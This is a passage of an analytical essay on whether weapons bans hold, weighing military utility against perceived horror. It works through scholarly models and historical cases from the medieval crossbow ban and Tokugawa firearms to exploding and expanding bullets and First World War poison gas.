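# Military utility and perceived horror as predictors of whether weapons bans hold

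## The claim and how it can be tested

A weapons ban is a rule, usually a treaty between states, that forbids armed forces to use a weapon or forbids states to make or keep it. A medieval Church council condemned the crossbow, and in 1868 governments meeting in St Petersburg renounced small exploding bullets in what many lawyers regard as the first weapons treaty among several states. Bans on poison gas, biological weapons, blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions followed over the next 140 years. Some of these rules have kept weapons off the battlefield for decades, while others broke down once a major war gave someone a reason to ignore them.

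A common explanation is that a weapons ban holds when people find the weapon abhorrent and it gives no decisive advantage, and fails when the weapon is too useful to give up. Military utility here means how much a weapon helps those who use it, as armed forces judged it at the time. A weapon gives a decisive advantage when it can change who wins and no other weapon could do the same job. Perceived horror is how abhorrent the weapon seems because of the wounds it causes, the civilians it kills or the order it threatens. Horror can become a stigma, a settled public judgement that using the weapon is shameful. Writers call the stigma a taboo when using the weapon becomes almost unthinkable.

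The explanation comes up often in arguments about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. (AI decision-support systems instead propose targets or plans to people, who give the order to attack.) Campaigners who want states to ban autonomous weapons point to the ban on blinding lasers, while sceptics point to the crossbow and the bombing of cities. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, found that neither side offered much analysis of which precedent fits.

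The claim has a strong form and a weak form, which are easy to confuse. In the strong form, a ban holds only if the weapon has low military utility and people see it as especially horrific. A single ban that held on a decisive weapon, or on one that few people found horrific, would refute this form. In the weak form, low utility and high perceived horror each make a ban more likely to hold. This form claims less, and there are so few well-documented cases that it is hard to imagine a record that would clearly contradict it.

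### Royse's inverse proportion

The utility half of the claim goes back at least to the 1920s. In *Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare*, Royse (1928) asked whether law could protect cities from bombers, and examined the records of the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907 to see what they had managed to limit. The delegates had left high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes alone. They had condemned expanding bullets, explosive bullets and the dropping of bombs from free balloons, which had almost no military value. Royse concluded that the rules of war restrict weapons "in inverse proportion, more or less," to their effectiveness. The qualifier is needed because the book describes only a tendency and has no scale of effectiveness. The foreword states more bluntly that no power in modern history had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own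 disadvantage.

The reasoning is that a state can hold people with conflicting interests to a rule, but no authority can do the same to states at war, so they accept the rules that require them to give up little. Royse's clearest example is privateering, a practice in which governments licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. At the Paris conference of 1856, Britain and France denounced it as barbarous. The United States, which relied on private ships to make up for its small navy, refused to give it up unless other states agreed to leave private property at sea alone. It accepted the ban later, as its navy grew, although privateering had become no more barbarous. Utility therefore depends on the state and the moment, and a ban can look minor to one government and ruinous to another.

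Royse did leave some room for horror under the term "social sanction", meaning the limits that the common culture of a period places on how people fight. These limits might hold back an indiscriminate weapon for a time if its use violently shocked neutral countries, but Royse considered them weak and thought governments could stretch them with propaganda. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American naval delegate at The Hague in 1899, gave horror even less weight. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) uses as an epigraph his remark that people have always called new weapons barbarous and have adopted them anyway.

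The evidence for the inverse proportion consists mostly of what conferences agreed rather than what armies did afterwards. The judgement that the expanding bullet was "inefficient" also dates from 1928. The British delegate in 1899 would have disagreed with it, since he had defended the bullet as a necessity in colonial wars.

### Three later models

Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, proposed six traits that make a weapon "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant". The first is effectiveness, which includes access and dominance. Access is the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons cannot reach, as burning fuel reaches soldiers in a bunker. Dominance is the ability to win outright, and nuclear weapons are the obvious example. Novelty can make regulation easier or harder. States accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombing but resisted them for submarines. Deployment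 mostly counts against a ban, because armies are reluctant to give up weapons that are already part of their plans.

Medical compatibility is the least expected of the six traits. Weapons whose wounds field hospitals already know how to treat tend to escape regulation, while states readily gave up weapons whose wounds resist treatment, such as those with fragments that do not show on an X-ray. Disruptiveness, meaning a weapon's power to upset the military or social order, is a strong sign that a ban will fail. Notoriety helps a ban, and Watts thinks patient campaigners can create it. Watts hedges all this heavily, cautioning that politics, religion, timing and even personalities may outweigh every trait of the weapon, and that even if a weapon is hard to ban, states may be able to limit how armies use it.

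Crootof lists eight conditions under which a ban is more likely to succeed, where success means that states both enact the ban and actually use the weapon less. Four of them describe the weapon:

- it causes unnecessary suffering, the legal term for injury beyond what is needed to put a soldier out of action;
- it is indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can aim it at soldiers without also striking civilians;
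- it is ineffective;
- a substitute exists, that is, a permitted weapon that does nearly the same military job.

The other four describe the politics: a clear and narrow rule, earlier regulation of something similar, public concern backed by organised campaigning, and commitment from enough states, including the ones that matter. Crootof does not expect much from the legal version of horror, the claim that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, on its own. Advocates of nearly every modern ban, successful or not, have made that claim, so repeating it barely improves a ban's chances unless the wounds also provoke a public reaction. In most of the failed bans, the weapon was extremely effective and nothing else at the time could do what it did.

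Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, build on both lists and reduce them to two questions. Desirability is how much states want a limit, which depends on the weapon's military value relative to its "horribleness". Feasibility is whether they could keep to one, which depends on how clear the line is, whether forces in the field can comply with it, whether each side can check on the other, and how many states have to agree. For example, nuclear weapons are plainly more horrible than chemical weapons, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons have far more military value. Feasibility accounts for cases in which states wanted a limit but could not sustain it. Outright bans have tended to last better than rules that allow a weapon against some targets and forbid it against others, because armies at war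 find such rules hard to follow and can easily stretch them.

Reciprocity underlies both questions. It is restraint that lasts because each side expects the other to retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth think it restrains states far more than law does, and find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether states keep it. Their shorter version of the argument, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Royse had doubted that the threat of reprisals did much to restrain anyone. If Morrow is right, reciprocity is a serious rival to the claim, since two armies that both have a weapon may refrain from using it out of fear of retaliation.

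In all of the models, effectiveness is a major obstacle to a ban, it matters whether the weapon is the only one that can do the job, and exceptions are possible. Scharre and Lamberth go a little further and say that Watts and Crootof both rank effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. That is fair to Watts but slightly too strong for Crootof, who declines in a footnote to discuss the relative weight of the eight factors.

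Watts finds that few if any attempts to outlaw a disruptive weapon have worked. Scharre and Lamberth, however, count a threat to the political or social order as part of what makes a weapon horrible, and so as a reason for states to want to be rid of it. Both can be right, because a weapon that threatens those at the top of an order gives them a reason to ban it and those lower down a reason to want it. If so, a threat to the social order may lead to many bans but very few that hold, even though horror is supposed to make bans more likely to hold.

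### The four combinations

Rating utility and horror as either high or low gives four combinations. The table shows the prediction for each under the strong form, the weak form, and the older view that whether a ban holds depends almost entirely on utility.

| Utility and horror | Strong form | Weak form | Royse: utility alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low utility, high horror | A ban can hold | Best odds | A ban is likely |
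| Low utility, low horror | No lasting ban, though the weapon may fall out of use anyway | Middling odds | A ban is likely, if anyone proposes one |
| High utility, high horror | States refuse a ban or break it | Middling odds | States refuse a ban or break it |
| High utility, low horror | States refuse a ban or break it | Worst odds | States refuse a ban or break it |

People usually cite the top row, but it is the least informative. Under every version of the claim, bans on horrible, useless weapons should do well, so a long list of them cannot show that horror matters or that the strong form is better than the weak one. The second row would separate horror from utility, but it will probably continue to have few cases because governments seldom call a conference about a weapon that is neither dangerous nor disgusting. The test therefore depends mostly on the third row. If a ban on a weapon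 that is both horrible and highly useful has held under pressure, the strong form is wrong.

The threshold for "high" utility matters because the usual wording sets it at a decisive advantage, which very few weapons provide. All other weapons then count as low in utility, including many that armies would hate to lose. Incendiary weapons, for example, do not win wars, and the suffering they cause has inspired long campaigns against them, yet armies may still lawfully use them against enemy soldiers. Watts attributes this largely to the lack of any other weapon that reaches dug-in troops as well. This does not refute the strong form of the claim, which says only that low utility and high horror are necessary for a ban to hold. But states may resist a ban on a weapon that is irreplaceable for even one small job. A fair test therefore has to account for both how much each weapon helped and whether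 a substitute was available.

### Kinds of ban, and what it means for one to hold

A use ban forbids states to use a weapon, and a possession ban also forbids them to make or keep it. Treaties that only cap numbers, such as the missile agreements between Washington and Moscow, are arms control but not bans. *Limiting harmful military technolgies* (Skiljan, 2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines among the weapons whose development is restricted by treaty. It lists undetectable fragments, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers only under restrictions on use.

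Whether a ban covers use or possession affects how hard it is to keep. A ban on use alone lets states keep their arsenals, so an army can break it quickly and its enemy can retaliate soon after. A ban on possession removes much of the temptation to cheat, because a violator must first rebuild a stockpile, but it also leaves the victim without the means to retaliate in kind.

Several of the rules on use belong to the CCW, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus and add protocols on particular weapons. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 127 member states as of July 2024. Of these, 120 had joined the protocol on undetectable fragments, 110 the one on blinding lasers, and 98 the one on explosive remnants of war.

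States agree a pre-emptive ban before anyone has used the weapon widely in war. Lamberth and Scharre count a fair number of successes, including the bans on blinding lasers, on nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed, and on military bases in Antarctica or on the Moon. They suggest that such bans can be easier because armed forces do not yet depend on the weapon. That seems right, but it also makes the successes weaker evidence than they look, since some of these bans, such as the one on Moon bases, prohibit something no state has had a pressing reason to do.

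A ban holds, as the term is used here, when states obey it even when breaking it would help them, above all in war. Wide membership is not enough. Crootof points out that a treaty could hardly be called successful if most of the world had ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon had not. A single violation also doesn't prove that a ban has failed. Scharre and Lamberth treat success as a matter of degree, and even the ban on chemical weapons, one of the best on record, has had violators.

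### Rules for a fair test

The most serious risk in testing the claim is circular reasoning about utility. If the fact that armies left a weapon alone counts as evidence that it was useless, every ban that held will appear to have covered a useless weapon, and the claim cannot fail. Assessments of gas show that this risk is real. Watts rates its military advantage as nominal and finds the ban unsurprising. Crootof writes that chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations, and treats the ban as an exception to the rule. Scharre and Lamberth also think gas is useful, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, and attribute the restraint to the suffering it causes and the fear of retaliation in kind. All of them already knew how the ban had fared when they made these assessments.

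A weapon's utility should be judged by what armed forces said and did before the outcome was known, using evidence such as staff studies, training, production orders and the arguments of military delegates. Spending is better evidence than speeches, because a delegate at a conference is bargaining and has a strong incentive to play down a weapon that rivals might be persuaded to give up. Military forecasts will sometimes be wrong, but that does not invalidate the test, because governments decide on the basis of what they believe at the time. The beliefs of the states that could use the weapon matter most.

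Horror needs the same treatment, because a ban can produce the horror that later seems to explain it. Crootof notes that the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines gets much of the credit for the growing stigma against them. Military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as forbidden because they are indiscriminate, without mentioning the treaty that bans them. Opinions expressed after a ban are therefore poor evidence of why states agreed to it, though they may help explain why states continue to obey it.

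Another reason legal verdicts are a poor measure of horror is that they depend partly on military utility. Suffering is "unnecessary" only in relation to some military purpose, so the less useful a weapon is, the more of the suffering it causes will count as unnecessary. (Watts reports that some of the experts whom governments consulted in the 1970s disliked the phrase "unnecessary suffering" because they thought all suffering in war is unnecessary.) What doctors, soldiers and newspapers wrote about a weapon is better evidence of horror.

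It also helps to split horror into wounds to soldiers, harm to civilians, and threats to the social order. The full title of the CCW refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", which covers soldiers and civilians. It does not cover threats to the social order, such as a weapon that lets a peasant kill a knight.

Finally, a ban is tested only when a state would gain by breaking it. The state must have the weapon, or be able to make it soon, and its commanders must see a use for it in a war they are fighting. If the enemy can retaliate with the same weapon, breaking the ban may bring no net gain, and reciprocity would produce restraint even without horror. The most revealing cases are therefore those in which a state with a useful, forbidden weapon fought an enemy that could not retaliate in kind, because restraint there is much harder to attribute to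 fear. Scharre and Lamberth note that Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas, a pattern that fits fear of retaliation better than horror.

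## Crossbows, Japanese firearms and exploding bullets

### The crossbow

Sceptics of weapons bans often begin with the crossbow. Scharre and Lamberth trace the ban to two Church decrees. In 1097 a synod under Pope Urban II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, and in 1139 the Second Lateran Council, under Innocent II, repeated the prohibition on pain of anathema, a solemn form of excommunication. The second decree condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" only against Christians and Catholics, so crusaders could still shoot at Muslims.

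Commanders had good reason to want the crossbow. According to Watts, by the eleventh century its bolts could reliably pierce the armour of the best-equipped knight, and a soldier needed little training to use the weapon.

Neither pope gave a reason for the ban, so historians have had to guess. Scharre and Lamberth reject the suggestion that killing from a distance struck people as inhuman, because medieval armies had long used ordinary bows without anyone objecting. Bows had a longer range, and archers shot into the air together instead of aiming at a particular man, as crossbowmen did. Scharre and Lamberth find it more plausible that the crossbow offended the elite, because a peasant with a little practice could now kill a knight who had trained hard to fight at close quarters. Contemporaries thought the weapon diabolical, and painters and sculptors showed demons holding it. Watts likewise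 finds little to justify a ban except the crossbow's power to upset the existing order.

Nobles bought crossbows regardless of how they felt about them. The weapon was widely used by the end of the twelfth century, only decades after the second decree, and remained the main hand-held missile weapon in most of western Europe until the fourteenth. Conrad III of Germany reportedly made using one punishable by death. Later, castle owners required their tenants to own crossbows, some cities made ownership a condition of citizenship, and noblemen gave them to one another as diplomatic gifts.

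England restricted crossbows for a different reason, which was to keep men practising with the longbow, a weapon that did much the same job. Parliament passed acts against owning crossbows in 1508, 1512, 1515, 1537 and 1542. The repetition suggests that many people ignored them.

Most accounts overstate how certain it is that the Church had banned the crossbow in war. The translation of the 1139 canon that Watts quotes mentions slingers and archers, but not crossbows. In a footnote, Watts reports a commentary that takes the canon to be about betting on archery at tournaments, which the synod of 1097 had supposedly dealt with already. Watts, who is not a medievalist, doesn't choose between this reading and the usual one. The wording gives the doubt some support, since a council that wanted to protect knights from a new weapon had little reason to include slings and ordinary bows. But if the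 canon was about betting, it is hard to explain why it covered only Christian victims.

If the usual reading is right, the crossbow was both highly useful and a source of great horror, and rulers broke the ban on it, as both the strong form of the claim and Royse's utility-only view predict. But the horror was unusual because it came from a threat to the social order, and the nobles who felt it most could lose a war if they gave up the weapon.

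### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan looks like the opposite case, a country that used guns on a large scale and then did without them for about 250 years. Firearms arrived in the mid-1500s, and tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the 1592 invasion of Korea. In 1603 Tokugawa Ieyasu, who had prevailed after a long period of civil war, founded the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government that lasted until 1867.

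The shogunate took control of the people who made firearms but never outlawed the weapons themselves. In 1607 it ordered all gunsmiths to move to the city of Nagahama and to get its permission before making any gun, and it approved almost no orders except its own. From 1609 it paid the gunsmiths a salary whether or not they made anything, and it bought a few guns at very high prices to keep them in work. Business was still so poor that some took up making swords.

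Scharre and Lamberth report that in the 1600s and 1700s Japan produced a few dozen large guns in even-numbered years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd-numbered years. At that rate, a century's output of small guns was at most 15,000, enough for about 3 per cent of the country's half a million samurai, the hereditary warrior class. Artillery stagnated as well. When Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853 to force Japan to open to foreign trade, the coastal defences were cannons more than 200 years old that fired shot of six to eight pounds, while Perry's guns fired 64-pound shot.

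The usual explanation of why Japan gave up firearms comes from Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), on which both Watts and Scharre and Lamberth rely. The explanation is partly cultural. Samurai regarded the sword as the soul of their class, and they made up 7 to 10 per cent of the population, while the warrior class in European countries was below 1 per cent. Guns were also a foreign invention, and Japan was closing itself to foreigners. But Scharre and Lamberth think politics mattered more. A single government controlled the whole country, its neighbours were weak, and no foreign rival threatened it until Perry arrived. Apart from a short rebellion by a Christian minority in 1637, it faced no serious threat at home either, so for two and a half centuries there were no battles in which guns would have helped.

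Henry VIII of England also wanted to restrict guns, but he had more threatening neighbours than Japan's rulers did. In 1523 he forbade anyone who earned less than £100 a year to own a gun, which in effect reserved guns for the upper class. Twenty years later he went to war with France and allowed every male aged 16 or over to have one.

Historians of Japan have disputed the idea that the country gave up guns at all. David Howell, for example, has argued that villagers owned large numbers of them throughout the Tokugawa period, mainly to drive wild animals away from their crops. The production figures can't be used to settle this, since they leave out the guns that lords and farmers already had. If Howell is right, Japan stopped fighting wars but kept many of its guns. Even writers who use Perrin's book differ over what the government wanted. Watts cites it to support the claim that the emperor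 set up the monopoly so that all firearms would be destroyed, which is hard to reconcile with the government ordering new ones for two more centuries.

The shogunate paid gunsmiths to sit idle, which suggests it still thought guns had value. Ieyasu had just won power by force, and he probably wanted to keep guns away from anyone who might try to do the same. The shogunate was disarming its own subjects, which is much easier than persuading rival states to disarm together, because a state can punish subjects who cheat.

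Tokugawa firearms fit low utility and low horror best of the four combinations. Guns had little military value during the long peace, and they fell out of military use without a ban, as the strong form allows. The evidence shows samurai attachment to swords more clearly than disgust at guns, though counting samurai disdain as horror would move the case up a row. Either way, the restraint lasted only while nobody had a military reason to end it. The government that replaced the shogunate modernised its forces quickly, and by the end of the nineteenth century Japan could match the European powers.

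### Exploding bullets

In 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire, then at war with each other, promised not to use poisoned bullets until the war was over. A broader agreement followed the invention of an exploding bullet in Russia. Russian engineers designed it in 1863 to explode when it hit a hard surface, so that a rifleman could blow up an ammunition wagon. By 1867 they had modified it so that it would also explode inside a person. Tsar Alexander II proposed an international ban, and delegates from sixteen states met in St Petersburg in 1868.

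The signatories of the St Petersburg Declaration renounced the use of explosive or incendiary projectiles under 400 grams. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) explains that this weight was an arbitrary line between rifle bullets and artillery shells. The signatories reasoned that an ordinary bullet already puts the man it hits out of the fight. An exploding bullet also hits only one man, so the worse wound gains the army nothing, while a shell can disable several men at once. The ordinary bullet was therefore a nearly perfect substitute against soldiers. It was a poorer one against ammunition wagons, and the Russians would have liked to keep exploding bullets for use against them. The conference preferred a complete ban because nobody could expect a soldier in the middle of a battle to save his exploding bullets for the wagons.

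The delegates gave up little. Apart from their use against wagons, exploding bullets were mainly useful for finding the range in mountains, where distances are hard to judge. The British officer who had designed one version also praised its "strong moral effect" on the enemy. Russia worried about the cost of an arms race. Prussia wanted the conference to consider other weapons too, but Britain and France refused to discuss a general rule, and Britain made clear that its small army depended on better technology. Major General John Ardagh, Britain's director of military intelligence, made the utility half of the claim well before Royse did. Thirty years after the conference, he wrote that the ban had lasted because the exploding bullet had never become an essential part of tactics.

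The declaration applied only to wars among its parties, so it did not protect most of the people in Africa and Asia whom European armies were fighting. Trobec reports the historian Scott Keefer's view that this limit shows humanity was not the ban's only aim, and perhaps not its main one. Another explanation for the limit is reciprocity, since few governments will restrict themselves against an enemy that has promised nothing. But that reasoning is hard to reconcile with the belief that the wounds were intolerable whoever suffered them.

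Exploding bullets then became more useful because there were new targets for which they worked far better than solid bullets. They could bring down aircraft, or penetrate lightly armoured vehicles and injure the people inside. By the early 1920s, draft rules for air warfare allowed exploding bullets to be used by and against aircraft. Armies later adopted exploding ammunition for heavy machine guns, and since the Vietnam War they have widely used 40-millimetre grenades fired from launchers. All of this ammunition weighs less than 400 grams, but other states hardly protested.

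A narrower rule survives. Scharre and Lamberth write that states have not followed the letter of the declaration but have kept to its spirit, because armies have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside the body. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the use of such bullets against people unlawful under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The United States rejects a rule that broad and, on Watts's reading, accepts only a ban on projectiles designed specifically to explode in a human body. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court does not list exploding bullets among its war crimes.

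In 1868 the exploding bullet had low military utility and caused horrific wounds, and the ban on using it against soldiers has mostly held, as every version of the claim predicts. Its later use against aircraft and vehicles is more informative. The wounds were still as horrible, but ordinary bullets were no substitute against these targets, so states set aside that part of the ban. They did so even though exploding machine-gun rounds are useful but not decisive in war.

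### Expanding bullets

For most of the nineteenth century, armies fired soft lead bullets that flattened inside the body and left large wounds. In 1874 Sweden proposed treating them like exploding bullets. The proposal failed because most continental armies used soft lead and replacing it would have cost too much. In the following decades armies adopted smokeless powder, which put so much force on a bullet that the lead needed a hard metal jacket. Jacketed bullets generally kept their shape and made smaller, cleaner wounds, and some people called them humanitarian. Trobec argues that a ban on expanding bullets became possible only after most armies had stopped using them, mainly for technical rather than humanitarian reasons.

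British soldiers in India complained that the new jacketed bullet passed straight through attackers, who kept coming. In 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began modifying the bullet so that it would expand, and British forces used these "dum-dums" in India and the Sudan. Reports of the wounds caused an outcry. In *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth attribute the later ban largely to this media spectacle.

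Some of the evidence against the dum-dum was weak. The German surgeon Paul von Bruns had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and described terrible injuries, but British critics pointed out that he had used soft-nosed hunting bullets, which differed in design from the dum-dum. They also argued, with some justification, that every modern rifle bullet could cause terrible wounds.

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the Swiss and Dutch delegates proposed a ban on expanding bullets such as the dum-dum. Ardagh, by now a British delegate, defended the dum-dum on grounds of utility and race. He said that a "civilised" soldier lies down when a small bullet hits him, but a "fanatical barbarian" keeps charging and may cut off your head. A Russian delegate replied that this distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. The Dutch, who also ruled colonies, said that ordinary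 jacketed bullets had served them well there, so even colonial armies disagreed about how much the dum-dum helped. Britain and the United States argued that a ban would only lead states to adopt larger bullets, and they were the only states to vote against it.

The other governments had an interest in banning expanding bullets, which were by then a British weapon. Britain's rivals could deprive it of them and claim a humanitarian success without giving up anything they relied on. Russia, which had called the conference, was struggling to pay for the arms race and hoped to isolate Britain diplomatically. Some delegates were no doubt sincerely disgusted by the wounds, but their votes are poor evidence of how much they would have given up because of that disgust.

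Britain's argument was flawed because the new declaration, like the 1868 one, applied only to wars among its parties and ceased to apply if a state outside it joined the fighting. Britain could have signed and gone on using dum-dums against colonial peoples. Watts thinks this limit probably explains why Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, but it does not explain the refusal in 1899. Britain may have refused partly because Ardagh doubted that the standard British bullet was good enough even for "civilized warfare". He wrote that without this doubt he would have been content to accept the ban. British factories were making expanding bullets at the time. The government may also have worried that any ban would discredit the use of dum-dums in the colonies, even where it remained lawful.

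Britain gave up expanding bullets in practice before it accepted the ban. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 it returned to the fully jacketed bullet, although it had not joined the declaration, and almost no British newspaper defended the dum-dum. Of these early cases, this is the best evidence that horror can restrain a state that believes a weapon is useful. It is not conclusive, because the Boers could have retaliated with expanding bullets, which were ordinary hunting ammunition. By 1907 the army had dropped its plans for expanding bullets, and a new Liberal government wanted to be seen as supporting arms control. The military delegates still recommended signing only if everyone else did, because they feared facing an enemy with more effective ammunition.

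States have mostly kept the rule since then, according to Coupland and Loye (2003) in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, who knew of alleged violations but no proven ones. The accusations show how strong the stigma became. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, describes how people used the label "dum-dum" to denounce enemies through both world wars, and reproduces a German propaganda postcard from about 1916 accusing the French of firing such bullets.

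The International Criminal Court can prosecute the use of expanding bullets only if the accused knew they would uselessly aggravate suffering. The United States never joined the 1899 declaration and denies that customary law contains a general ban. Its forces have used expanding bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations, though not as standard issue. Watts sees a growing list of such exceptions.

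Police forces around the world routinely use expanding bullets because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through the body and hit a bystander. The US Department of Defense takes this routine use as evidence that states do not consider the bullets inherently inhumane. Defenders of the ban can reply that a police officer has to stop an attacker at once, while in war it is enough to put a soldier out of action, but Ardagh said British soldiers also needed to stop charging attackers at once. The wound is the same in both cases, so its severity alone cannot explain why people find it shameful in war but acceptable in policing.

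Expanding bullets had low utility and high horror, if only a decisive advantage counts as high utility, because jacketed bullets did nearly the same job. Many British officers in 1899 would have considered them more useful than that, so they are a somewhat harder test than exploding bullets. But the declaration did not cover the wars in which Britain valued expanding bullets most, against enemies who were not parties to it and had little means of retaliating in kind.

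## Poison gas

### From The Hague to Ypres

The Hague conference that renounced expanding bullets in 1899 also renounced shells whose only purpose was to spread suffocating gas. The ban was pre-emptive, since no army had such a shell yet. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted it largely because they did not expect it to matter much. According to *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, all the major powers except the United States and Japan ratified it. Like the declaration on expanding bullets, it applied only to wars among its parties and lapsed if an outsider joined the war. A separate Hague rule, which every major power accepted, forbade poison and poisoned weapons in general.

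French and German troops both used tear gas in the first months of the First World War. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and let about 150 tonnes of chlorine drift over the Allied trenches along a six-kilometre front. The defenders panicked, and the Germans took more than 1,800 prisoners. But the German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, had seen the attack mainly as a diversion and had no reserves ready to exploit it.

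*One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann et al., 2017) reports that defenders of such attacks argued after the war that the Hague rules covered gas fired from guns but not gas released from fixed positions. The distinction soon made no practical difference. Britain released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and both sides went on to fire gas shells, which the Hague declaration plainly forbade. By the armistice, gas shells made up about half of the artillery ammunition that Germany fired, 35 per cent of France's and 25 per cent of Britain's. Reciprocity can sustain a ban, but in this case it helped to destroy one because each side treated the other's violation as permission.

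Gas injured far more people than it killed. Simon Jones, a military historian, puts the number of victims at about half a million in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (2015). 24/7 Wall St.'s *If Chemical Weapons Return, We're All in Danger* (2025) repeats a much higher count of 1.3 million victims and 90,000 deaths. Even 90,000 would be only about 1 per cent of the war's military dead. Of the 160,970 gas casualties admitted to British medical posts between July 1917 and November 1918, 1,859 died. According to American figures compiled after the war, gas caused a little over a quarter of American casualties but killed only about 2 per cent of the men it injured, while bullets, shells and other weapons killed about a quarter of the men they hit.

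These figures come from armies with good masks. Russian soldiers had almost no protection when German forces first released gas from cylinders against them in May 1915. Vladimir Ipatieff, a chemist who led Russia's wartime work on gas, recalled that the attack poisoned 7,000 to 8,000 men in one night and that most of them died.

### What gas does for an army

Against soldiers with masks, gas works mainly by making them less effective. It first forces them to put the masks on. A soldier in a mask sees badly, breathes with effort, struggles to give or hear orders, and is exhausted after several hours. One British captain noted that a German wearing his mask was easier to capture.

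Gas slows soldiers' work by forcing them to wear masks. Masked gun crews fire less often, so both sides in the First World War used gas shells to suppress enemy artillery before an attack. At Arras in 1917, gas also harmed the horses that pulled German ammunition wagons, and the guns began to run short of shells. Gas could also reach men sheltering from shellfire, because it sinks into trenches and dugouts.

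Some gases also make ground hard to use. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, is an oily liquid that blisters skin through clothing and can stay on the ground for days. In its first three weeks of use, it caused 14,276 British casualties, more than all earlier gas attacks on British troops combined. German troops on the defensive in 1918 soaked areas with it so that attackers had to go around them.

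The wind was the first serious limit on the use of gas. At Loos the air was almost still, but the British could not postpone the battle, and some of the chlorine lingered around their own trenches. It caused 2,639 British casualties in three days, seven of them fatal. The prevailing wind on the Western Front blew from the west, towards the German lines. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army there, had worried about this before the Allies had any gas. Gas shells made armies less dependent on the wind, though a strong wind could still disperse the gas.

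Protection improved quickly. The British army issued 2.5 million chemically treated hoods in June 1915, and by January 1917 all its troops had a mask connected to a box of filters. Masks could not stop mustard gas from burning the skin, but they prevented most deaths. Gas also hampered attackers, because their own troops had to cross the ground they had contaminated.

Sheffield (2021), in *Gas Warfare in the First World War*, concludes that gas was far less destructive than artillery and disappointed those who had expected it to win the war, but played a significant part in the Allied victory of 1918. That seems a fair judgement of its military utility. The armies with the most experience of gas planned to use more of it in 1919, which is hard to explain if they thought it useless. But they always used it alongside high explosive, which could achieve most of the same effects.

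### The Geneva Protocol and the growth of a stigma

The ban on poison gas had failed completely, and Price and Tannenwald attribute its revival partly to accident. In the United States and Britain, chemical companies wanted tariffs on foreign competitors and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive peacetime cuts, so both publicised wildly exaggerated accounts of what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas were making similar predictions to argue against it, so hardly anyone had a reason to correct the exaggerations.

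At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and restrict only its use against cities. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. Delegates accepted it because they thought it repeated earlier treaties and because it left them free to prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

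The protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. Many governments also attached reservations that let them use gas against states outside the protocol and against any enemy that used it first. Japan signed without ratifying, and the United States did not ratify until 1975. During the Senate's debate in the 1920s, David Reed of Pennsylvania complained, with some support from the casualty figures, that the protocol would make Americans blow their enemies up or stab them with bayonets when they could have blinded them for an hour with gas.

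Price and Tannenwald use such arguments to trace how the stigma formed. In their account, nothing about gas made a taboo inevitable. It was easier to defend against than most other new weapons, and other weapons caused more destruction without becoming taboo. Instead, each ban became a reason for the next, until few people remembered how little the delegates of 1899 had thought they were promising. Violators' justifications also changed. In 1915 Germany openly argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men to pieces with shells, but Italy in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s used gas without claiming that it was humane.

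Price adds in an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that the public grew used to pictures of bombed civilians but never to pictures of gassed ones. If he is right, a long period without use can strengthen the stigma against a weapon, whatever caused the restraint at first.

The account is persuasive about the treaties but may understate how strongly soldiers felt about gas. Many loathed it even while they were using it, and lobbyists and diplomats exaggerated a fear that already existed. One British officer wrote that gas did less physical harm than people imagined but more psychological harm, because it could lie unseen in low ground for days.

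### Why the major powers held back in the Second World War

Almost everyone expected gas to be used in the Second World War. Britain issued masks to its civilians, and the main powers built up large stocks. Yet none of them used gas against another major power on any significant scale. Writers usually attribute this to gas's low military utility, fear of retaliation or the stigma against using it.

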